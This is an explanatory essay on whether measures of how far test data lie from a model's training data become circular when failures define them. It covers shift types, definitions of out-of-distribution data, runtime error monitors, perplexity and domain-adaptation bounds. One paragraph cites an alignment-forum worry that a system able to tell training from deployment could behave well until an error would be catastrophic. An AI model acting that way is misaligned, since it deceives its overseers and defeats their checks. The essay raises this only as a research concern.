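# Circularity in defining generalisation distance by where models fail

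## What does it mean to say that a test lies far from a model's training data?

A machine-learning model learns from a set of examples, its training data, and people then use it on new cases. Generalisation is the model's success on those new cases. When it fails, engineers and researchers often say the test was too far from the training data. That distance has no standard unit. Some measures compare the data directly, some are based on how the model processes the data, and some replace distance with a rating of how hard the test is. They differ in how much they depend on the model whose failures they are meant to explain, and in whether they could have predicted those failures before anyone saw them.

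### One classifier, by day and by night

In *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021) collected day and night pictures of ten kinds of common object. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier that names the object in a photograph, on 1,000 daytime pictures of each kind and tested it on 300 of each kind by day and 300 by night. Over three runs, it correctly named an average of 80.39% of the daytime objects and 48.31% of the night-time ones. Guessing would have scored about 10%, so the network kept much of what it had learned, but its accuracy was 32 points lower at night. ResNet-18 is small and old by the standards of 2026, but it is a clear example because we know exactly which pictures it learned from.

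A distribution describes which cases occur and how often. The training examples come from the training distribution, which here consists of daytime photographs of ten kinds of object in equal numbers. The cases on which people test or use the model come from the test distribution. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) write the two as P_tr(X,Y) and P_te(X,Y), where X is the input (the pixels) and Y is the correct answer (the object's name). If the two are equal, new cases differ from old ones only by chance. Any difference between the distributions is called a shift. Shifts are common, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) lists as examples scans from different machines and hospitals, lane markings in different cities and speech in different accents.

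Nightfall changes the inputs but not the correct answers, since a bicycle at midnight is still a bicycle. P(X) changes while P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives the usual name for this, covariate shift, and contrasts it with concept drift, where P(X) stays the same and P(Y|X) changes. Concept drift happens wherever people revise their categories. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) mentions diagnostic criteria for mental illness, job titles, and the names of soft drinks, which vary from one part of the United States to another. A third type, label shift, changes how common each answer is, as when most of the test pictures are of cars.

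A distance computed only from inputs cannot detect a change in the labelling rule. If two test sets contain the same photographs and only the rule for labelling them differs, every comparison of the photographs gives zero, but a model that learned the old rule will still fail on the new one. Researchers also cannot always measure a change in the inputs separately from a change in the labelling rule. To tell whether the right answer for an input has changed, they need that input, or one close to it, in both the training and test data, which they lack if one set has only daytime pictures and the other only midnight ones. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues formally that the existing measure of change in P(Y|X) is ill-defined where training and test inputs do not overlap, and proposes a replacement that researchers can estimate from finite samples.

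### From a difference to a number

Shift is either present or absent, whereas a distance measure assigns a number. The measure's inputs and outputs depend on whether it is applied to one case or many.

For a single case, the rule takes the new input and the training data, or something computed from the training data, and returns a score. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the common form, which computes a score S(x) for the input x and treats x as in distribution if S(x) is at least a threshold λ, and as out of distribution if it is lower. The score here measures how near x is to the training data, with higher scores meaning nearer. Someone has to choose λ separately.

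For a whole test set, the rule compares two collections and returns one number for the gap between them. *Explanation Shift* (2023) defines a new dataset as out-of-distribution when its inputs follow a different distribution from the training inputs, which is a property of the whole dataset rather than of any single input. A test set containing only daytime photographs of bicycles has no strange photographs, but it still differs as a set from training data in which bicycles were one of ten kinds of object. Conversely, a set of ten thousand ordinary pictures and three bizarre ones is near the training data on average, so the average is of little use to someone who depends on those three.

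Even for one case, "near" has more than one sense. It might mean that the training distribution has a high probability density at that point, or that the training data contain similar examples. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) explains why a point can be near in the first sense but not the second when inputs have many dimensions, as images do. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution has its highest density at the centre. But with 10,000 dimensions and a standard deviation of one unit in each, nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about 100 units from the centre, and practically none fall near it. A case at the centre therefore has the highest density but resembles none of the training examples.

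The measures in use fall into three families.

An input-space distance is calculated from the data alone, using pixels, words, or a record of how someone made the test, so it is the same for every model. In a companion experiment, Lengyel and colleagues rendered artificial objects under a lamp, trained on images at a colour temperature of 6,500 kelvin, and tested at other brightnesses and at temperatures from 1,900 to 20,000 kelvin. The difference between the training and test lamp settings gives a distance that is known before any network runs, and the plain network's accuracy fell quickly as that distance grew. Distance can be defined for text in a similar way. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses letter puzzles in which one operation turns APPL into NCCY by moving each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and another turns NCCY into CCYN by moving the first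 letter to the end. A test counts as in distribution if training included the same operations, partly out of distribution if training included only some of them, and out of distribution if it included none.

A distance inside the model is computed from the assessed model's response to an input, such as its activations (the numbers its internal layers produce) or its confidence in an answer. Such a measure is model-relative, meaning that a different network would give a different distance for the same images. Lengyel and colleagues averaged their network's activations over a normally lit test set and over a dark one, then took the L2 distance between the two averages, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. Darkness shifted the activations in every layer.

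A difficulty label rates how hard an item is, based on human judgement, a rubric or the results of other models. It does not measure distance from the training data, and an item can be hard without being far from that data. For a model trained on daytime photographs, a blurred daytime photograph is close to the training set even if it puzzles every human rater. People can easily recognise a bus in a sharp picture taken at midnight, though the picture resembles nothing in the training set. Difficulty labels belong in the comparison because people also use them to predict which items a model will get wrong.

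### What "out of distribution" leaves open

A test far from the training data is usually called "out of distribution" (OOD), which most plainly means that the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this standard definition, which they call difference-in-distribution. They argue that researchers use the term ambiguously, and that people may therefore believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. For example, if a model is trained on daytime photographs, slightly brighter daytime photographs are OOD by this definition, and so are chest X-rays. A method that copes with the brighter photographs has then "generalised out of distribution", even though this result doesn't show whether it would work on the X-rays.

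Farquhar and Gal replace the single term "OOD data" with four narrower ones: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. In their ordinary sense, these names also fit test sets from other papers.

Transformed data are familiar data that somebody has altered. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) cites ImageNet-C, which contains artificially corrupted pictures from the large photograph collection ImageNet and keeps their original labels.

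*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes two test sets that illustrate related and complement data. Both are for classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of documents in sixteen categories, with almost no documents that were created on a computer. The first test set is a related distribution. It covers twelve of the same categories with documents from new sources, most of them from after 2006 and many of them digital from the start, and a good classifier should label them correctly. The second is a complement because it contains ordinary documents of types that the sixteen categories do not cover. No available label is right for these documents, so the best a classifier can do is assign no label.

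When synthetic data come from a formula, the designer chooses the environments and so knows exactly how large the shift between them is. Yu and colleagues describe a toy example in which a number E sets the environment. A cause X₁ has variance E², the target is Y = X₁ plus noise of variance E², and an effect of Y is X₂ = Y plus noise of variance 1. The correct coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ is 1 in every environment, but for predicting Y from X₂ it is 2E²/(2E²+1), which is about 0.67 when E is 1 and 0.95 when E is 3. A model that relies on X₂ will therefore be off in every environment except the one it was trained in.

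Other writers define "out-of-distribution" (OOD) differently. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) reserves the term for inputs that share no meaning with the training data, which would exclude the night photographs. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, had already objected to calling any second dataset OOD and wanted tests whose inputs differ in meaning from the training data. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers still count only new classes, while others also count changes of style, context or domain. People also misapply their own definitions. According to the RVL-CDIP audit, later studies treated receipts and business cards as foreign to the benchmark, although its "budget" category contains receipts and its "resume" category contains business cards.

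Large general-purpose models make the question harder because they have several training distributions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, separate pretraining on text or images, fine-tuning on instructions with model answers, and later training on people's preferences. They define an input as OOD for a given stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for example if its probability falls below a threshold for that stage. A coding request in an unusual format may be likely under the pretraining data but unlikely under the instruction data, in which case the model has the knowledge but fails to follow the instruction. Developers often do not disclose the pretraining data, or document it only in part, so outsiders who want to calculate an input-space distance have the test inputs but not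 the full training data.

### What people want the number for

The practical aim is to know before use where one can trust a model. Yu and colleagues describe this as finding the safe and risky input regions of a given model. Someone who knew those regions could decide whether to use the model and for which cases, choose the most suitable of several models, or collect more data where the model is weak. This knowledge matters most when the model can't be retrained, as with a rare disease for which few records exist. A user could also act case by case. Wang and colleagues list what a system might do when it detects an unfamiliar input: look something up, call a tool such as a calculator, abstain, or pass the case to a human.

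The need is greatest where nobody can check the answers. Yu and colleagues point out that correct answers for the new setting are often hard to obtain, so the people deploying a model have only the inputs and can't score its outputs. Wang and colleagues add that generative models tend to fail silently, producing fluent but wrong output with no sign of trouble. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, have a further worry. A discussion of *distributional shifts* on the forum LessWrong observes that wrong answers have consequences in use but not in training. A system able to detect that difference could behave well until an error would be catastrophic, and the inputs at that point might look ordinary.

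Researchers judge whether a distance does this job by comparing it with the failures that later occur, and they often report two statistics. Rank correlation measures how closely two lists agree in order. It is 1 if the test sets with larger distances always have higher error rates, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and near 0 if error rates tend neither to rise nor to fall with distance. Because it uses only order, even a perfect rank correlation doesn't show whether the farthest test set will lower a model's accuracy by five points or fifty. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between forecast and outcome, whether the forecast was too high or too low. If a measure forecasts accuracies of 80% and 60% on two test sets and the model scores 75% and 70%, the gaps are 5 and 10 points and the mean absolute error is 7.5 points.

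Either statistic is meaningful only if the distance was not defined by the failures themselves. Suppose someone says that a classifier missed a bicycle at night because the photograph was far from the training data and, when asked how they know it was far, replies that the classifier missed it. This amounts to saying that the classifier failed because it failed, and nobody can use that to decide whether to trust it with the next photograph. Defining distance this way also makes it change when the photographs stay the same. Lengyel and colleagues' plain network named 48.31% of the night-time objects correctly, while a second version, with an added first layer that evens out differences in brightness, named 59.67%. *Similarity Min-Max* (2023) later reported 53.32% for a plain ResNet-18 on the same benchmark. If "far" means "missed", then 52%, 40% or 47% of the night photographs lie far from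 the daytime ones, depending on the network, though the scenes are equally dark in each case. A distance may legitimately vary with the network, as the distance between activations does, as long as one can compute it without knowing which answers were wrong.

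## When is a distance measure circular, and when does it only depend on the model?

Whether a distance measure is circular depends on what is used to compute it. A model-independent measure, such as the difference between Lengyel and colleagues' lamp settings, uses only the data. A model-relative measure, such as the distance between activations, also uses the model. A failure-defined measure uses the correct answers as well, since it counts a case as far when the model got it wrong.

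A simple way to check whether a distance measure is circular is to try computing it without the correct answers. This is impossible if the distance is defined by the model's failures, because identifying failures requires the answers. Researchers can still compute a model-independent or model-relative distance, and later use the answers to test whether the model failed where the distance was large.

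"The model fails far from its training data" is true by definition only if failure is what makes a case far. Otherwise it can be false, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports an experiment in which it was. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The network had no label for dogs, so every answer was wrong. They measured distance from the training data with the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an input's activations lie from the centre of the nearest training class, adjusted for how much activations normally vary in each direction. They scored this measure by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar case as farther away than a random familiar one. The AUROC was 0.537, and random guessing would give 0.5.

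The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so the two produced similar activations. It failed on all the dogs, yet by this measure they were hardly farther away than familiar images. The paper concludes that such distances measure the wrong thing, because they show whether an input's activations are unusual and not whether the input comes from a different distribution. That may be a good reason to distrust the measure, but the measure isn't circular, because a distance defined by failure would have put every dog far away, whatever its activations.

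### Two models and three test sets

Suppose we train two models on the same data and test both on sets A, B and C. For each model, let the failure-defined distance of a set be the percentage of its cases that the model gets wrong.

| | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, accuracy | 95% | 70% | 40% |
| Model 1, failure-defined distance | 5 | 30 | 60 |
| Model 2, accuracy | 60% | 90% | 50% |
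| Model 2, failure-defined distance | 40 | 10 | 50 |

For each model, the rank correlation between distance and error rate is 1, and using the distance to predict the error rate gives a mean absolute error of 0. Both results come from comparing a list of numbers with itself, though they would be remarkable for a measure defined independently of the error rate.

The distances also contradict each other if they are supposed to describe the data. Model 1 ranks the sets A, B, C, and model 2 ranks them B, A, C. Both models had the same training data, so A cannot be both nearer to it and farther from it than B.

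Nobody has tested either model on a fourth set, D. Its failure-defined distance is its error rate, which is what we wanted to predict. The scores on A, B and C don't constrain that error rate.

By contrast, a measure could be taken from the data alone, such as how much darker the photographs in each set are than the training photographs. Suppose this gives A, B, C and D distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. It orders the first three sets correctly for model 1, but it has A and B the wrong way round for model 2, where the rank correlation is only 0.5. This measure fits the known results less well, but it has some content because it predicts that both models will do worse on D than on C, and a test on D could show that this is wrong.

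The two models in the example rank the sets differently, so a measure that ignores the model cannot order the sets correctly for both. A model-relative measure could, because it can put B nearer for model 2 than for model 1. Researchers therefore have a good reason to let a distance depend on the model.

### Defining the boundary by failure on purpose

Some researchers draw the boundary around a model's failures deliberately. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, study runtime monitors, which are programs that check a neural network while it is in use and reject predictions that seem unsafe. If f is the network and Ω(x) is the correct answer for an input x, they define the scope of the model as

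D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

The scope, D_f, is the set of inputs that the network gets right. A perfect monitor would accept everything in D_f and reject everything else. They call the attempt to build one out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection. A different network would have a different scope, so it would need its own monitor. OOD detection instead tries to identify inputs that come from the training distribution, and this set is the same for every network trained on those data.

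Guérin and colleagues think the boundary of the training distribution is too vague to be useful. They took a ResNet-34 that labelled 93.7% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly and brightened the images in steps. Accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, and it isn't obvious at which step the images became out of distribution. They also cite Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, who found that in spaces with as many dimensions as images have, even ordinary test images almost never fall inside the region the training images enclose. On a strict reading, only the training images are safely in distribution.

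Guérin and colleagues remark that one could remove the ambiguity by calling a set of images OOD whenever the network's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user has chosen. With a threshold of 75%, set A in the example above would be in distribution for model 1 and OOD for model 2, and set B would be the reverse. This definition is failure-defined, so "accuracy is below 75% on OOD sets" would be true of every possible model. They note that OOD in this sense depends on the network and describes only whole sets, never single images. They suggest the definition could help detect a decline in performance over time, which is a different problem from the one most OOD detection tries to solve.

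They propose keeping the monitors but changing how researchers score them. The training distribution and the model scope can differ in two ways. If the network is right about an unfamiliar input, a good OOD monitor rejects a correct answer and makes the system less available. If the network is wrong about a familiar input, the monitor lets a dangerous error through. OOD detection is a proxy for catching errors, and they argue that the proxy is unnecessary because researchers can easily use labelled test sets to count how many errors a monitor catches.

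To test how much this matters, they used three image collections as familiar data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They paired each with nine OOD sets. Three contained new classes, three contained altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated), and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. This gave 27 OOD datasets, which they tested on two architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, for a total of 54 scenarios.

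They began by simulating a monitor that detects OOD images perfectly, which is easy because the experimenter knows which collection each image came from. Even with new classes, where the network can't be right about any OOD image, the monitor missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the scenarios, all of them on familiar images. When the OOD images were altered or attacked, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers. These percentages depend on the networks, because a more accurate network would make fewer errors on familiar images for the monitor to miss. Some of these networks made many such errors. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) report in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that the CIFAR-100 versions of the same pretrained networks were right on only 73% of ordinary test images.

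Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, two that used activations and four that used the network's output scores. The ranking depended on whether the task was to catch the network's errors or to detect OOD images. A monitor named Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the activations of the training images and rejects whatever falls outside them, clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no such lead in detecting OOD images. Someone who picked a monitor by its OOD score could therefore end up with one that is worse at catching errors.

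They also suggested fitting the monitor without the training images that the model misclassifies. Standard practice is to include these images, as if they were examples of safe inputs. A ResNet-34 got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, and leaving those out raised the share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77% on average, while the share of its rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%. The gain is small but consistent across scenarios. This use of known errors isn't circular, because they come from the training data and the researchers tested the monitor on other images.

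For the same reason, the whole procedure avoids the problem of the three test sets. Failure defines what the monitor has to detect, but the monitor's predictions are based on activations or output scores. Because these are separate from failure, the monitor can be wrong, and in the experiments it often is.

The answers do enter, however, in the choice of cut-off. Five of the six monitors produce a score and need a cut-off, and the researchers used the one with the best F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of rejections that were justified. Finding that cut-off requires knowing which cases the monitor should have rejected. Guérin and colleagues say they left the choice of cut-off aside, and Dang and colleagues took it up two years later with 24 monitors and the same kinds of threat. The cut-offs worked best when they were tuned partly on examples of the threat that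 the monitor would later face. Tuning on eight other kinds of threat gave worse performance, and adding the right threat to the eight made no statistically detectable difference. Knowing how a network fails on blurred and brightened images was thus of little help in setting a cut-off for an unfamiliar attack, much as the scores on A, B and C were no help with D. For someone who doesn't know which threat to expect, Dang and colleagues advise tuning on ordinary data alone.

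### Catching errors and explaining them

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, apply the same idea to the term OOD. Most earlier work looked for one cause, usually an object of a new class. They propose detecting any example a deployed model cannot predict correctly, whether the class is new or the picture is blurred. They then compare detectors across different architectures, training strategies and sources of unfamiliar data. The 2021 survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* already had both definitions, describing OOD detection first as finding samples from a different distribution, and later as finding samples to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

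The choice between these definitions changes what counts as a good detector. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) set seven detectors to reject 75% of images from new classes. All seven also rejected many altered images that the classifier had labelled correctly, and far more of these than of the correctly labelled ordinary images. Rejecting these altered images is reasonable under the definition based on distributions, because they come from a different distribution, but every such rejection is a mistake under Averly and Chao's definition.

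If the purpose is to catch errors, their definition is the better one. A hospital that uses a network to read scans wants to stop wrong readings from reaching patients, so it should judge a monitor by the errors it stops. An unfamiliar scanner matters only if it leads to wrong readings, and wrong readings from a familiar scanner matter too.

The definition gives the hospital a target, but the model's scope can't explain or predict a misread scan, for the same reason that calling a night photograph "far" explained nothing when "far" meant "missed".

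*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), a paper on aircraft landing that shares three authors with the 2022 paper, keeps these roles separate. It calls the model scope "purely theoretical", since determining it would require the correct answer and the model's prediction for every possible input. It then restricts what each type of monitor may use. An OOD monitor may use only the input or data recorded with it. If it also used the model's activations, nobody could tell whether an alarm meant that the image was strange or that the model had misread a normal one. An OMS monitor uses the activations or the output, and researchers judge it by the model's errors. In the terms used here, the OOD monitor is model-independent, the OMS monitor is model-relative, and only the target is failure-defined.

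They tried both on a small network that finds the runway in a picture taken during approach. The network made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic runway images it had not seen in training. The OOD monitor checked four properties of each image, including brightness and saturation, and rejected images with extreme values. The OMS monitor compared the network's output-layer values with those from its correct detections in training. Each monitor caught about a fifth of the errors, but the OOD monitor also rejected more images that the network had handled correctly (15.0% of all images, against 6.6% for the OMS monitor).

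Under the heaviest noise, the OOD monitor rejected every artificially corrupted image. It therefore caught all of the network's errors, which occurred on 81.6% of the images, while the OMS monitor caught about one in seventeen. But the OOD monitor also rejected the 18.4% that the network got right. Rejecting every image may be the right policy for an aircraft whose camera has failed, but it doesn't help predict which images the network will get wrong.

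The term "model scope" has since acquired a second meaning, which makes it easy to confuse two kinds of measure. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) also work on landing, with a network that locates the corners of the runway. They split its activations into 512 recurring components, some of which respond to things like runway edges and markings and others to the look of a particular simulator. They count an input as in scope if the components on which the network's output depends are present. This can be checked without knowing where the runway is, so their measure is model-relative, whereas Guérin and colleagues' scope is failure-defined.

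The measure reached an AUROC of 0.96 using only about 34 of the components. The images it was meant to reject were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame, so the result shows that the measure can detect whether there is a runway to find. A pilot would also need to know whether the estimate of the runway's corners is good, and the result doesn't show whether the measure can detect that.

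### Is perplexity a circular measure?

A comment on the LessWrong forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* directly raises the suspicion of circularity for language models. The post proposes training AI systems on a wider range of ethical decisions so that their good behaviour carries over to new ones. It argues that the distinction between in and out of distribution is too coarse, using an example from its author's past work helping to train networks to recognise forks. For a network trained on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork falls between familiar examples, whereas a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is unfamiliar in several ways at once.

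The commenter likes the picture but cannot see how to apply it to text. Forks vary in tines, material and viewing angle, but sequences of words have no such obvious dimensions. The commenter says one could measure the model's perplexity, "but that seems tautological", since out-of-distribution inputs are exactly those the model isn't familiar with. The author replies that nobody really knows how to describe these dimensions and they probably depend on training in complicated ways. For example, a model trained to be honest might have learned to be honest in general, or only when someone can check.

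Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens x₁, …, x_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) )

Perplexity depends on the model because different models give different probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. If a model gives each of those tokens a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and if it gives each one 1/2, the perplexity is 2.

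It is also tautological if "unfamiliar" just means "high in perplexity", because "the model is unfamiliar with high-perplexity text" is then true by definition, and the commenter is right. But OOD usually refers to where the text came from, which doesn't determine its perplexity. A list of random passwords has high perplexity even for a model trained on many such lists, because no one can predict the next character. A dull paragraph from a source missing from the training data may have low perplexity, because it resembles many paragraphs the model was trained on.

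To test whether a model makes more mistakes on questions with higher perplexity, someone can compute each question's perplexity before marking the answers. It would count against the claim if the model solved an arithmetic problem whose bizarre spelling gave it high perplexity, or failed on a low-perplexity question such as a famous riddle with one word changed so that the familiar answer no longer fits. So perplexity passes the check of withholding the answers, but experiments have to show whether it predicts errors well.

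Perplexity becomes circular as a distance measure in two cases. The first is when the text being scored includes the correct answer. The score then reflects how low a probability the model gave that answer, which is close to measuring whether it would have got the question wrong. The second is when the task is itself predicting text. Perplexity is then the model's score on the task, so saying that the model predicts high-perplexity text badly is a tautology. The same perplexity score can still be a legitimate forecast of performance on a different task.

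### "It was outside the training distribution"

In public debate, people often explain a language model's failure by the limits of its training. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, says in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that he has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the distribution of their training data but tend to break down outside it. He sees new support for this in a 2025 paper by Iman Mirzadeh and other researchers at Apple, who gave puzzles to "reasoning models", language models that write out intermediate steps before answering.

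One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Marcus reports that Anthropic's model Claude solved fewer than 80% of the puzzles with seven discs and almost none with eight, and that OpenAI's o3-mini did no better. Mirzadeh told him that the models did not improve even when the researchers gave them the solution method and they only had to follow the steps.

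Marcus published his general claim decades before these models existed, so he did not invent it to fit this result, and it does give reason to expect failures of some kind. But it doesn't specify where the training distribution ends. Marcus himself points out that programs for solving the puzzle are freely available on the web, so the puzzle itself was probably in the training data. To say that four discs lie inside the distribution and eight lie outside, we need some difference between them other than the fact that models fail on eight.

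Length is an obvious candidate. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, which is 127 moves for seven and 255 for eight. But longer solutions could cause more failures regardless of the training distribution. If a model made mistakes at a constant rate per move, a success rate of 80% with seven discs would imply about 64% with eight. Claude did much worse than that, so a constant error rate can't fully explain the result. Its error rate might have risen as the answer grew longer, or the full list of moves might have been longer than it would write out. Marcus concedes that many people also fail with eight discs, and few would say that the eighth disc lies outside a person's training distribution.

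The comments below his article show how the explanation could become circular. One reader reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a correct solution for eight discs. Another got a correct solution for nine and wonders whether OpenAI had adjusted its model to make this work. These are single, informally reported attempts, so they are weak evidence of how reliable the models were. Still, the second reader's suspicion is natural. People can explain a model's failure by saying the task was outside its training distribution, and a later model's success by saying someone added the task. Either explanation may be true, but without separate evidence about the training data, no result could count against the theory, because people use the results to decide where the distribution ends.

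To make the claim testable, its supporters would have to say in advance what the training data contain, how they measure a task's distance from those data, and at what distance they expect the model to fail. They would also have to fix the conditions, such as whether the model may write and run code, and not change the rule after seeing the results. For the Tower of Hanoi, they might say that a certain model's training data include written-out solutions for up to six discs. They might then predict that, without code and with enough room for the whole answer, the model will solve at least 90% of puzzles with six discs or fewer and under 10% of those with nine or more. Regular success with nine discs or regular failure with five would refute this. Outsiders can seldom check a commercial model's training data, so the test would need a model with public training data or one the researchers trained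 themselves, as in the letter-puzzle experiments.

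## Can a distance computed without the right answers be guaranteed to track failure?

Leaving the correct answers out of a distance keeps it from being circular, but the distance then measures only how much the data have changed. A model's error depends on whether they changed in the places where the model is wrong.

Suppose a model classifies photographs of vehicles by whether they have an engine. The training photographs are 49.5% cars, 49.5% buses and 1% bicycles, and the model has learned to output "yes" every time. It is wrong only on the bicycles, a region of inputs we can call R, so its error rate on the training distribution is 1%.

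A common measure of shift is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same set of inputs B:

TV(P, Q) = max over B of |P(B) − Q(B)|

The total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no inputs in common. Suppose the model moves to a city where half the vehicles are bicycles, a quarter are cars and a quarter are buses. The probability of R has grown from 1% to 50%, the distance is 0.49, and the error rate is 50%. In another city, 98.5% of the vehicles are buses, 0.5% are cars and 1% are bicycles. The distance is again 0.49, but the error rate is still 1%, because probability has moved only from cars to buses, and the model is right about both.

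*Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) gives the general fact. If the model and the correct answers stay fixed, the change in error equals the change in the probability of the region R where the model is wrong. Total variation limits any increase in that probability to 0.49, so the error can't exceed 50% in either city. But the error can be anything from 0% to 50%, and narrowing that range requires knowing where R is, which means knowing the answers.

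*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a drop in accuracy into three parts. The first comes from hard but familiar cases becoming more common, the second from a changed relation between inputs and answers, and the third from cases that were rare or absent in training. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained on data from West Virginia to predict whether people have jobs was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. In the example of the city of bicycles, the error rises by 49 percentage points. The formula assigns about 47 of these to the third part, because bicycles were rare in training, and the other 2 to the first. The method needs some correct answers from the new setting, such as Maryland, so it can't forecast a drop before those answers are available.

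### An upper limit on the error

Theorists have looked for a distance that ignores harmless changes and still needs no answers from the test data. The standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Write S for the training distribution, T for the test distribution and h for the model. For questions with two possible answers, and leaving out a term for sampling error,

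ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

Here ε_T(h) is the model's error rate on the test distribution, which we want to know, and ε_S(h) is its error rate on new cases from the training distribution, which we can measure.

H is a class of models, such as all the classifiers that add up weighted word counts. HΔH refers to the sets of inputs on which two models in H disagree, and the divergence is

d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 max over h, h′ in H of |Pr_S[h ≠ h′] − Pr_T[h ≠ h′]|

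Computing it requires no correct answers. We would take every pair of models in H and compare how often they disagree on training inputs with how often they disagree on test inputs. If one pair disagrees on 5% of the training inputs and 30% of the test inputs, and no pair has a larger gap, half the divergence is 0.25.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model in H can reach on the two distributions:

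λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

If the model in H with the lowest combined error is wrong on 3% of training cases and 4% of test cases, λ is 0.07. λ is large when the correct answers for the same inputs differ between the two distributions, or when no model in H is accurate enough on both.

To prove the bound, let h* be the best compromise. On the test distribution, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on test inputs at most ½ d_HΔH more often than on training inputs. On training inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. Adding these terms gives the bound.

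With a training error of 10% and the values above, the test error is at most 42%. This bound does not predict the actual error, which could be 10%, or lower if the test cases are easy.

The vehicle example shows how the choice of the class H affects the limit. If H contains a model that is right about everything, λ is 0. In the city of bicycles, half the divergence is 0.49, and the limit of 50% matches the actual error. In the city of buses, the limit depends on the other models in H. If some pair disagrees about buses and nothing else, the limit is again 50%, although the actual error is 1%. If no two models in H disagree about cars or buses, the divergence is 0 and the limit is 1%. With a well-chosen class, the divergence can therefore exclude a harmless shift that total variation would count in full.

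Ben-David and Blitzer's team illustrated the theory with Amazon reviews, using classifiers that judge whether a review is favourable. They estimated the distance between two types of product by training another classifier to tell their reviews apart. The estimates were useful for comparing products, but the team did not present them as estimates of the error itself. When the training reviews were of books or DVDs and the test reviews were of clothing, the distance alone was well above ½, the error rate expected from guessing. The estimate also can't provide a guarantee, because it is a lower bound on the true distance and the theorem needs an upper bound, which is too hard to compute even for these simple classifiers.

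Ben-David and colleagues could not calculate λ from what they assumed was available, because it includes an error rate on the test distribution. They point out that anyone with enough labelled test data to estimate λ accurately wouldn't need to rely on a model trained elsewhere. They left λ out because they judged it negligible for reviews, where one classifier can probably serve all products by giving weight to words that are favourable everywhere. This judgement is reasonable, but it comes from knowing how people write reviews, not from the distance.

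### The same inputs with different answers

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that even a cleverer theorem could not do without λ, using pairs of situations that look the same to anyone who lacks the test answers.

In one of their constructions, the training inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. With illustrative values filled in, the right answer is "yes" below 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "yes" again above 0.9. Each available model has a single cut-off, answering "yes" below it and "no" above. The best model puts the cut-off at 0.7 and is wrong only above 0.9, which gives it an error of 10%. The test inputs all fall above 0.9.

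Suppose a model answers "no" to every test input. If the rule is the same as in training, every correct answer is "yes" and the error is 100%. If the rule for this range has changed to "no", the error is 0%. The training data, the model and the test inputs are identical in both cases, so the total variation distance is 0.9 in both. Any other distance computed without the test answers must also be the same in both cases, including distances between activations and measures of the model's confidence, even though the errors differ. The Ben-David bound holds in both cases only because it exceeds 100%.

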